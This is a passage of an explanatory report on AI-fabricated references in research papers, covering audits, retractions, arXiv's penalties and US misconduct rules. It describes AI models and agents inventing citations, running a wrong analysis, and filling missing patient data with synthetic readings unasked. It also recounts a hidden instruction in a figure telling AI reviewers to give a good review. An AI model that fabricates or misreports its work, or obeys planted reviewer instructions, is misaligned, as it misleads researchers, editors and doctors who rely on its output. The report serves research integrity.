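Suppose that 0.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.8% have none now. In a million new references, 8,000 would have no match, and about 3,000 of those would probably be fabricated. Researchers can therefore use this method to estimate how many references are fabricated, but they can't tell which ones or accuse any particular author.

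The estimate assumes that the ordinary error rate stayed the same. It could have risen if, for example, databases had not yet listed the newest works that papers from 2025 cite. That probably doesn't explain most of the increase, because the rate was also higher in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing.

Determining whether an individual reference is misprinted or invented takes more work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after manual checks. One of the 30 had a real title and the correct venue but listed several prominent researchers who had not written the paper. Zhao and colleagues' software, which checked only titles, would have counted it as genuine.

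### Why the two largest audits disagree

Topaz's team published its audit in the medical journal *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. Two years later the figure was one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277.

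Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone.

| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million from PubMed Central's open-access subset | 2.5 million from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central |
| Period of the total | January 2023 to 18 February 2026 | 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with no identifier required |
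| What the total counts | Individual references found in no database | Unmatched titles above the rate before language models |
| Total | 4,046 | 146,932 |

The preprint servers account for only part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in three years.

Most of the difference probably comes from the identifiers. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives each paper an identifying number. HealthDay (2026) reports that Topaz's team kept only references that carried one, excluding the other 23%. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team then looked up the paper belonging to each number and compared it with the reference. When the two differed, the team filtered out likely false alarms and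 searched four databases for the remaining titles. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of the four, since a title found in any of them meant the reference just had the wrong number.

But a paper that does not exist has no number of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried a real paper's number. One Retraction Watch reader suggests that publishers' software may have attached such numbers by mistake. The team excluded about 28.5 million references, or roughly 760,000 a month. If only 1% of those from August 2025 were fabricated, they would account for nearly all of the 8,140.

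The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as an approximate minimum. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 would be false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the audit gave too little detail about its methods. Zhao and colleagues' total is a better guide to the scale of the problem, but it is partly a projection, because their data ended in August and they assumed that the trend continued until December.

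In both audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes the timing partly to the 100 to 200 days that papers take to be published, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Publication delay cannot be the whole explanation, since preprints appear within days and show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect newer tools that search the web and write the citations themselves.

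### Who cites papers that do not exist

Both audits found fabricated references spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that fabricated references come mainly from many authors accepting a model's suggestions, most of which are real, without looking up each one, rather than from a few dishonest people.

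Some cases are much worse. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 fitted its narrow surgical topic. Topaz's team also found two authors whose 11 joint papers in a single surgical journal contained a total of 15 fabricated references. That pattern may point to a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

Inexperienced researchers are overrepresented among those whose papers contain fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period, and counted how much each paper's last author had published by 2022. After allowing for ordinary matching errors, they found that last authors whose papers had fabricated references had published about 62% less on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. This gap had largely closed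 by 2025, so the researchers most likely to cite nonexistent papers were also producing many more papers than before.

People who know a field less well are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. They may also have fewer colleagues to notice it for them, since authors working alone or in small teams had higher rates of fabricated references than large teams. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv subfields, rates rose with the estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect).

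Established scientists get most of the undeserved credit from fabricated references. When a fabricated reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, so a model's suggestions may distort who gets cited even when every cited paper exists.

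### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, although they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that fabricated references were several times more common in them than in accepted ones. Presumably the moderators were reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation, because the moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject.

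Peer review removed few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. They report that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it doesn't reflect outright rejections by journals. It may also be somewhat too high if it includes real but obscure works, which nobody had reason to remove.

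Choosing a more influential journal gives readers only limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had lower rates of fabricated references and the least influential tenth had higher rates, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

Fabricated references can also make later ones harder to detect. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work only because other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works they could not trace. A careful author who looks up one of these titles might conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues' procedure would also treat an invented title as real once several papers had copied it.

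### Counts from machine learning conferences

The best-known conference counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and fabricated references. Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and published a list of 100 fabricated references. The company has given two figures for the number of affected papers, 51 and 53, both about 1% of those scanned. It had earlier found at least 50 fabricated references in papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that reviewers had given some of those ICLR papers 8 out of 10.

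GPTZero benefits commercially from high counts. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that ICLR hired the company to check future submissions. GPTZero's definition of a fabricated reference is also broad, since it includes real papers with invented co-authors or paraphrased titles. One research team whose paper was listed replied that a mistake in generating the reference had garbled a real source, and supplied the correct one. However, GPTZero says its staff checked every item by hand, and it published the list, so anyone can repeat the check.

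Academic researchers with no such product have found the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one fabricated reference, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

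### What the counts reveal about checking

A fabricated reference reaches print when a model invents it and nobody notices. The share of published references that are fabricated is therefore *a* × *h* × *u*, where *a* is the share of all references that come from a model, *h* is the share of those that are invented, and *u* is the share of invented references that people fail to catch. In PubMed Central, the fabricated share was about 0.27% in August 2025. An *h* of one fifth is near the bottom of the range in the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. At that value, people would have missed 27% of the invented references if models supplied 5% of all references, and about two thirds if models supplied 2%.

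Nobody has measured *a*, so the counts show that many authors skip an easy check, but not what proportion do. The counts could also become misleading as the tools improve. If models produced half as many fabricated references, the published rate would halve even if nobody checked more carefully.

A false reference does not prove that a result is false. The NeurIPS board made this point to Goldman, suggesting that an author might have asked a model only to format a half-remembered citation. In the drug study, the nonexistent reference and the incorrect regression are separate errors, and correcting one would not fix the other. A fabricated reference is likely to do more damage in a review article, because the article's conclusions rest on the works it cites. CIDRAP reports that reviews in the *Lancet* audit had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types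 of paper.

Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit was "simplistic" because it did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't. He considers citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem. The available figures support him. In a meta-analysis that he and Resnik cite, almost 17% of the statements that medical papers attributed to their sources were inaccurate, and about 8% were not supported by the source at all. That 8% is some thirty times the estimated rate of fabricated references in PubMed Central. Scientists were misusing sources long before language models existed, and nobody yet knows how much AI has added to the problem.

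Journals that screen references automatically may quickly remove most of the fabricated ones, but misused references will be much harder to find. Screening would be worth doing, although it would also remove the easiest sign that authors had not checked the rest of the paper.

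## Corrections, retractions and bans

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team flagged for fabricated references remained in the literature without correction, which means that publishers had acted on about 45. According to Retraction Watch, this figure dates from the team's audit in February 2026. Some of the papers were then only weeks old, and many publishers had probably not heard about the problem. The figure therefore reflects how rarely journals find fabricated references themselves, not how they respond to complaints.

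### From complaint to decision

Suppose a reader tells the journal about the nonexistent reference in the drug study. The editor looks for the cited paper and asks the submitting author to explain. The author might supply a real paper whose details the agent garbled, admit that nobody checked the draft, or not reply. If doubts remain, the editor can ask for the data and code.

An editor who suspects misconduct can also ask the authors' university to investigate. The university can interview its researchers and discipline them, which a journal cannot do. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions decide whether it occurred. The editor or publisher still decides what happens to the paper:

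- A correction fixes the faulty part and leaves the rest standing.
- An expression of concern warns readers during an inquiry, or when the evidence is inconclusive.
- A retraction covers the whole paper, although the text usually stays online.
- The editor can also decide that the complaint does not justify a notice.

Authors can request a retraction or object to one, but the decision is not theirs.

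The process usually starts only if somebody happens to notice a problem. Jessica Waite, a librarian at a hospital in Sheffield, England, became suspicious when a colleague could not find two references from an article on bowel surgery. She looked up the journal issues where they should have appeared and found different articles. Twelve of the surgery article's 14 references did not exist, and the Springer Nature journal that published it later retracted it.

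### The Hong Kong fertility paper

On 17 October 2025, *China Population and Development Studies*, another Springer Nature journal, published a paper on falling fertility in Hong Kong. The lead author, Bai Yiming, was a PhD student at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean there, was the corresponding author, responsible for oversight. The other four authors came from three universities and the government's statistics department.

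A social media user then wrote that, according to a friend, many of the references looked like AI hallucinations. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reported that at least 20 of the 61 appeared not to exist. One of them named Yip himself as an author.

On 9 November, Yip apologised for himself and Bai. He said that she had used AI to help with the references without verifying them, and that he had learned of this only after seeing the allegations online. He denied any breach of academic integrity, saying that the content was not fabricated and the paper had passed two rounds of review. He said the other authors had given advice and helped with data analysis, and he promised a corrected version within days.

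The journal initially took a similar view. On 10 November, Springer Nature issued a correction, saying the errors did not affect the conclusions, data or theoretical framework, according to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*. Yip was on the journal's editorial board, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt the quick verdict. Four days later, the publisher added an editor's note announcing an investigation under COPE guidelines, according to The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references*.

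The journal retracted the paper on 15 December, 36 days after the apology. Springer Nature acknowledged in the retraction note that the editorial office had neglected to check the references, according to Ngo's *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (2025). Two days after the retraction, HKU announced its findings, which confirmed that AI had generated some of the references and that the student had not disclosed this, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). Yip, who had asked for the retraction, stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of his faculty and the university. Bai became subject to the university's disciplinary procedures.

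Yip lost these posts over references that someone else had put in the paper. Ratti's view that senior authors are responsible for trusting blindly seems to fit the case well, especially as one of the cited papers was attributed to Yip, who could have recognised that he had never written it. HKU mentioned no penalty for the other four authors in its statement. It could have disciplined only one of them, because the other three did not work there.

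### Retractions in 2026

In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its editors, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, and its deputy editor, Rosalind Latiner Raby. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The people who would normally have handled a complaint had written the editorial, so the publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated. It asked the authors for details that would verify the references, decided that their replies did not address the concerns, and retracted the editorial on 12 November. Because the authors could not account for the references, Taylor & Francis did not have to prove that AI had produced them.

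Retraction Watch (2026) reported in July that an ethics journal owned by BMJ Group had retracted a high school student's paper that contained fabricated references. The retraction notice also cites "evidence of peer review manipulation", but Caroline White, BMJ Group's media relations manager, declined to elaborate. The student agreed to the retraction but did not respond when Retraction Watch asked how the references had got into the paper. He presumably had no university post, so the retraction may be the only formal consequence.

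Publishers also retract papers for attempts to corrupt peer review. Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, found a preprint containing an instruction to AI reviewers to give it a balanced but ultimately good review. The authors had hidden the instruction in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The version published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* also contained the instruction, and the publisher has retracted the paper.

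Nobody seems to have published a total of retractions that involve generative AI. Retraction notices would be a poor source for one, because a publisher can retract a work for unverifiable references without deciding how they arose. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. The publisher said it no longer had confidence in the book's reliability. Topaz's team wants research integrity databases to add a separate category for fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. That would make such retractions easier to count, but it would not show which involved AI.

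### Correct or retract?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. They write that authors "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper" and that retractions might lead authors to check their references more carefully.

David Resnik disagrees, and told Retraction Watch that the choice depends on the reference's role in supporting the results. Topaz similarly favours retraction when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, and gave the urology paper with 18 of them as an example. When one or two are incidental to the findings, he thinks correction and transparency may be more proportionate, since many of these cases are probably honest mistakes.

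Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting all 2,810 papers in the audit. About 2,560 of those papers had only one or two fabricated references. If those references were all incidental, Topaz's rule would require at most about 250 retractions. The real number would be higher, because a single reference can be essential to an argument, particularly in a review article.

Bauchner and Rivara are right that authors answer for the whole paper, but that does not mean every fault requires a retraction, since authors who publish an honest correction have also answered for their error. The case for automatic retraction therefore has to rest on deterrence, or on what a fabricated reference implies about the rest of the paper. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article called such a reference clear evidence that the authors had neither read the source nor written the paper. That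 conclusion is too strong if, as the NeurIPS board suggested, some authors only asked a model to format a reference.

Another commenter asked whether journals should also retract every paper that cites a real source for a claim the source does not support. This is a serious problem for the strict rule. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which 8% of citations were unsupported. At that rate, if unsupported citations are spread evenly, about 92% of papers with 30 citations contain at least one.

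Resnik and Topaz's approach also has a weakness, because correcting the drug study's reference would leave the wrong regression in place. Retracting the paper for that reference alone would warn doctors without telling them that the analysis was wrong. When a reference is fabricated, it would be better to examine the data and code before choosing a remedy, though this would take much more of an editor's time.

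In the Hong Kong case, HKU's statement concerned only the references and mentioned no fault in the data, so the journal apparently issued a correction and then a retraction on much the same facts. Robert Davison, who edits the *Information Systems Journal*, told reporters covering the case that editors in different fields and countries disagree about how serious the misuse of AI is. He rejects manuscripts with fake references immediately and informs the authors' institutions in severe cases. Taylor & Francis returns such manuscripts to the authors and usually rejects them only if the doubtful references are more than a small proportion or substantially damage the manuscript's integrity.

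### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv penalises authors who submit AI output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for this on 14 May 2026. Tay points out that he announced it in posts on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv already penalised breaches of its code of conduct, but until recently had no standard sanction for inappropriate AI use.

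The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model had generated. Dietterich's examples, reported by Research Information, include hallucinated references, a chatbot's offer to revise a summary, and a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. He argues that readers cannot trust anything in such a paper. Moderators can apply this test without AI-detection software, but The Next Web notes that it will not catch plausible mistakes. In the drug study, the nonexistent reference could lead to a ban but not the wrong regression.

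arXiv imposes the one-year ban only after a moderator flags the evidence and a section chair confirms it, according to ETV Bharat (2026). A first offence is enough, but authors can appeal. The ban applies to every listed author, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Afterwards, they can post a manuscript only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it. This condition is a weak check on references, since Zhao and colleagues found that most fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints survived peer review. It is still a heavy penalty, because it removes the main advantage of a preprint, speed.

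### Objections to the ban

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked whether arXiv expects every author to check every citation, even one in a language the author cannot read or on technical material that only a co-author understands (Futurism, *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). Dietterich's announcement implies that arXiv does, since its code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for all of a paper's contents, however the authors generated them.

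Miller's objection is stronger for some checks than for others. An author who cannot follow a cited paper's argument can usually still check whether the paper exists. But the submitting author might ask a chatbot to reformat the reference list after a co-author has checked every entry in the final draft. Banning the co-author for errors the chatbot introduced seems unfair, and it is unclear whether an appeal on this ground would succeed. Under arXiv's rule, the Hong Kong paper could have led to bans for all six authors, including the government statistician.

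Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, called the policy far too strict. He objected that a stray prompt can slip into the supplement of an otherwise good paper, and that the peer-review condition makes the penalty for one sloppy mistake permanent. Dietterich's comments to *Nature* suggest the reply that authors who do not check for such simple things may not be checking other things either. This argument is more persuasive when the mistake is a reference that nobody looked up than when it is one leftover line in a hundred-page supplement.

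Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that offers AI-assisted peer review, argued that banned researchers will take their work elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this does not justify letting them post irresponsible research on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together.

Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references probably reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and respond to appeals. He argued in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that authors would have little reason to change if staff pursued only a few cases. If arXiv penalised one in 50 offending papers, an author who submitted five in a year would have about a 10% chance of a ban. In the same article, Anna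 Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the policy, which she saw as aimed mainly at paper mills, and noted that legitimate authors could appeal.

### What has happened since

It is hard to tell how often arXiv has used the ban. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a *Nature* report, says that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. It gives no number and may be referring only to the policy's announcement.

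Submissions to arXiv have continued to grow, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier (Gault, 2026). This does not show that the ban has failed, since authors could be submitting more papers and checking them better. But it leaves arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, with less time to look for evidence of unchecked AI use. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was far from deploying them.

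On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Like NIH's limit on grant applications, the cap requires no proof of how anyone used AI. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland warned that co-authors could get around it by taking turns submitting. In the cap's first month, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap also affects authors who check their work. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, acknowledged that it had slowed the release of many good papers, and in October nearly 4,000 manuscripts were waiting to appear.

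## When an AI fabrication is research misconduct

arXiv can ban authors once it has evidence that they did not check a model's output. A finding of research misconduct requires more, because it also depends on what the authors knew. The consequences can be heavier too, since a finding can restrict a scientist's federally funded research for years.

A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, sets the test for research misconduct in US health research. It applies to research that the Public Health Service supports, including everything NIH funds, and to applications for that support, whether or not they succeed. Universities investigate their own researchers, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US health department (HHS), reviews the results. Universities have had to follow the current version of the rule, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024),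 since 1 January 2026.

### The four elements

The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the requirements for a finding of research misconduct. The definitions in the first item below come from a government-wide policy issued in 2000, which Resnik and Hosseini quote.

- Somebody fabricated, falsified or plagiarised. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving credit.
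- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, which means that it is more likely true than not.

The rule excludes honest error but does not define it. HHS proposed a definition but dropped it after several commenters objected that it did not make the term clearer. The university or HHS must prove misconduct, and must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error.

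Under the HHS rule, it is evidence of misconduct if an author knowingly destroys records after hearing about the allegation. The rule has no such provision for an author who never saved her agent's logs, but HHS left committees free to draw their own conclusions in other circumstances.

### Recklessness and carelessness

An author who tells a model to invent patients acts intentionally. Most authors who publish an AI system's fabrications probably did not want them, so their cases will depend on whether they were reckless. The rule did not define recklessness until 2024. Now a person is reckless if she proposes, performs, reviews or reports research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

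The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026), a guidance document for universities, divides recklessness into three things to prove: the person did or reported the research, she knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and she was indifferent to that risk. She must have known of the risk in the particular circumstances; it is not enough that she departed from accepted practice or should have taken more care. An author who overlooks the risk, or does too little about it, is careless rather than reckless.

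This can be hard to prove. Suppose a committee is 80% sure that an author knew of the risk, and 60% sure that she was indifferent if she did know. It is then only 48% sure that she both knew and was indifferent, so it cannot make a finding of misconduct if it judges the allegation as a whole.

Few misconduct findings have rested on recklessness alone. In the best-known case, from 2018, an administrative law judge decided that ORI had not shown that a researcher, Kreipke, acted intentionally or knowingly. According to HCCA, an association of compliance officers, the judge still found misconduct because Kreipke had used data and images without validating them. Kreipke had known since joining the laboratory that it was disorganised and kept poor records.

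The judge applied a definition of recklessness as acting without proper caution despite a known risk. "Indifference" may be harder to prove. An author who knows that AI agents make mistakes and spends only two minutes checking the code has not been properly cautious, but she has not been wholly indifferent.

Resnik and Hosseini argue that researchers who do not check AI output at all are reckless, because models are well known to invent facts and citations and to copy text. Under ORI's test, this argument is incomplete, because a particular author may not know about a well-known risk. This objection matters little for invented references, since by 2026 few scientists could plausibly claim never to have heard that chatbots produce them, and an author whose disclosure statement mentions the problem has admitted knowing about it.

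With errors like running the wrong regression, someone can know that agents make coding mistakes without knowing of a risk of *falsification*, and a committee might treat these as different kinds of knowledge. ORI's test also rewards ignorance to some extent, because a researcher who skipped her university's AI training has a better defence than a colleague who attended it and then checked the AI's work just as little.

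### ORI's guidance on generative AI

On 14 August 2026, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) issued guidance for universities on misconduct cases that involve generative AI. In its summary, ORI tells committees to ask whether the research falls within accepted practices, regardless of how the researchers used AI. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, explains that the guidance creates no new type of misconduct and leaves the legal standard unchanged.

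According to Ankura, a committee may use an AI detector to find leads but may not base a finding on its output alone. Even a perfect detector could not show that any data are false or that the author knew of a risk. The committee has to look for evidence of either in drafts, data files, emails and interviews. ORI warns that plagiarism software may miss copied passages in AI-generated text.

Disclosing AI use can help an author defend herself, but a committee can still find misconduct. If the drug study had disclosed the agent, a committee would find it harder to argue that its authors had tried to hide anything, but they would still have to explain why nobody checked the agent's analysis. Failing to disclose AI use is more serious when AI generated or processed the data, because readers may then believe the researchers obtained the results another way.

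ORI does not say which uses of AI are accepted practice. Committees can consult the policies of funders such as NIH. ORI suggests that a university's own AI policy may also help them, but it does not require universities to have one. The guidance also does not specify which prompts and outputs researchers should keep. Ankura points out that these may be in personal accounts or temporary chat histories, which a university could struggle to recover after a complaint.

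### When a reference counts as data

A reference is usually neither data nor a result. According to Ankura, ORI accepts in its August guidance that a nonexistent reference may therefore fall outside the definition of fabrication. ORI makes an exception where references are part of the research data, as they can be in a literature review.

Resnik and Hosseini had argued for this in March, having previously believed that invented references were never misconduct. They start from a federal definition of research data as the recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. Most references only give credit, provide background or justify a method, but review articles and bibliometric studies, which measure patterns in the literature, need references to validate their findings. In their example, a systematic review reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular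 reaction to a drug, but none of the five exists. The reviewer has made up evidence for the finding, as a chemist would by inventing five measurements.

Resnik and Hosseini admit that counting some invented references as fabricated data may seem to stretch a definition whose drafters were probably not thinking of AI. But the drafters did not limit data to laboratory measurements, and a review contains little other evidence to fabricate. A second objection is that universities could face a large number of allegations. Resnik and Hosseini reply that they are not asking anyone to audit the existing literature, and that most invented references would not qualify as misconduct.

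Official statements have not been fully consistent. In a joint notice in May 2026, NIH and ORI warned that presenting nonexistent references "overtly as real" could be data fabrication, without limiting this to references that serve as data. The August guidance is narrower and fits the rule better. Bauchner and Rivara, the former journal editors who want every paper with a fabricated reference retracted, go much further and would treat every such case as misconduct, which the text of Part 93 does not support.

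The May notice also mentions cases unrelated to references. Researchers may commit misconduct if they generate data with AI and claim to have obtained them another way, alter images with AI without full disclosure, or use AI to copy substantial amounts of text. NIH and ORI say they do not plan to object to responsible uses of AI.

The National Science Foundation addresses whether a researcher can commit fabrication when a machine made up the data. Its policy, which NIH quotes, covers misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI-based tools, so an author can't argue that the agent did it. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, revised in 2023 by the academies' federation ALLEA, uses the same three categories of misconduct as the US rule. It also lists hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as an unacceptable practice,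 so a university applying the code could object to the concealment even if every result were correct.

### The four authors of the drug study

If NIH funded the drug study, Part 93 would apply. The nonexistent reference was cited only for background, so under the August guidance it would probably not be fabrication, even if the authors knew it did not exist.

The regression is a result, and it used the wrong column, so the paper misrepresents the research. A committee could regard that as falsification if an author had the required state of mind. Publishing an agent's analysis of a drug without checking it is probably also a significant departure from accepted practice, although the committee would need evidence of what researchers in the field normally do.

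The committee has to consider each author's state of mind separately. Three of them skimmed the paper, but they may not have known the same things. Suppose their positions were as follows.

| Author | What the author knew | Reckless about the regression? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting author | An agent ran the analysis and nobody checked it | Only if she also knew that it might misrepresent the data |
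| Second author | An agent ran the analysis; he assumed that the submitting author had checked it | Probably not, though he was careless |
| Third author | An agent ran the analysis and nobody checked it | As for the submitting author |
| Fourth author | Nothing about an agent | No |

On these facts, a finding of misconduct against any of them seems unlikely. It would be just as unlikely if the error had led doctors to harm a patient, because harm is not an element of misconduct. The journal could still retract the paper.

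The result changes if the submitting author ignored a warning. Suppose a colleague had emailed her that the same agent had presented one set of readings as another in an earlier project, and she submitted the paper without checking for this. She would have known of the particular risk, and the Office of Research Integrity includes emails from the time in the evidence it recommends. A finding of recklessness would be quite likely. If she had instead searched the code for the fault and missed it, the committee would have trouble showing that she was indifferent to the risk.

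Now suppose there was no warning, but the four had written a systematic review of the drug's side effects, and the agent had invented some of the studies they counted. The references would then be data. Because the authors could hardly deny knowing that models invent references, leaving the list unchecked could be reckless fabrication, at least for those who knew that an agent had compiled it and nobody had checked it. An invented reference in the review's introduction would probably still not count as misconduct, because no finding would depend on it.

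The clearest case would be undisclosed synthetic data. Suppose that 30 patients missed their last appointment and the published trial reports AI-generated readings for them as measurements. If the submitting author asked for those readings, she fabricated data intentionally. If the agent filled the gaps without being asked and she never noticed, the committee would again have to show that she knew it might fill them. If the paper had said that the 30 readings were estimates, the authors would not have passed them off as measurements. Statisticians often estimate missing values, although a reviewer might object to the method.

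### Completed findings

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) does not seem to have published any finding that involves generative AI, and it publishes very few findings of any kind. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 446 allegations received that year and 127 cases closed after a university investigation. ORI made a finding of misconduct in two of those cases. In 43, it agreed with the university that there had been no misconduct. In the other 82, the university had found misconduct, but ORI decided that a separate federal finding was unwarranted or that the university's own measures were sufficient.

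Some of those 82 cases could involve AI. HHS had proposed letting ORI publish notices of university proceedings that did not lead to a federal finding, but withdrew the idea after many commenters objected, partly over confidentiality. The lack of published findings is therefore weak evidence about how often researchers commit misconduct with AI.

The findings published in 2026 seem to concern more familiar methods than AI fabrication. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026) describes a former cancer researcher who falsified data in two grant applications and must be supervised in any federally funded research for three years. In another case, the Office of Research Integrity found that a researcher had spliced and relabelled images of protein tests in documents including a 2019 progress report, about seven years before the finding. If cases involving AI take as long,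 findings about papers written with the first version of ChatGPT may not appear until around 2030.

### Setting standards in advance

Spector-Bagdady, a lawyer and bioethicist, thinks that because of AI, misconduct rules should no longer rely on proving intent after the fact. Models invent data and copy text, so she expects researchers to publish false or plagiarised material unintentionally more often. A rule that requires intent excuses them. She also expects deliberate fraud to become harder to prove. In one test, researchers had GPT-4 fabricate a dataset that showed a statistically significant difference between two eye operations, and it looked authentic. Investigators have often relied on messy notebooks or missing data as evidence, but a dishonest researcher can now generate the data when asked for it.

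She compares misconduct rules with two other systems. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show an injury. Scientists who experiment on people must follow rules set in advance, such as getting consent, and can face penalties for breaking them even if nobody is hurt. She wants similar rules for AI in research. If the accepted practice is to disclose that AI generated a figure, a researcher who does not do so should face consequences, whether or not anyone can show that the figure is false.

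The drug study supports her first reason. Suppose the university had required someone to compare every variable in an agent's analysis with the data file and sign a dated record of the comparison. The submitting author would have broken that rule, and the missing record would show it. Nobody would have to prove what she knew about agents, so avoiding the training would no longer help her. The rule would also make recklessness easier to prove, because a researcher who had read an explanation of the risk could not plausibly deny knowing about it.

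Her second reason is a less convincing argument for disclosure rules. A researcher willing to generate a false dataset will also be willing to leave the AI out of the methods section, and the university may find the omission as hard to prove as the fraud. Because so few authors disclose AI use, strict enforcement would mainly catch those whose omission somebody happened to discover. Rules about records would work better. A university could require researchers to deposit raw instrument files as they collect them, which would make it much harder to produce a convincing dataset after an accusation.

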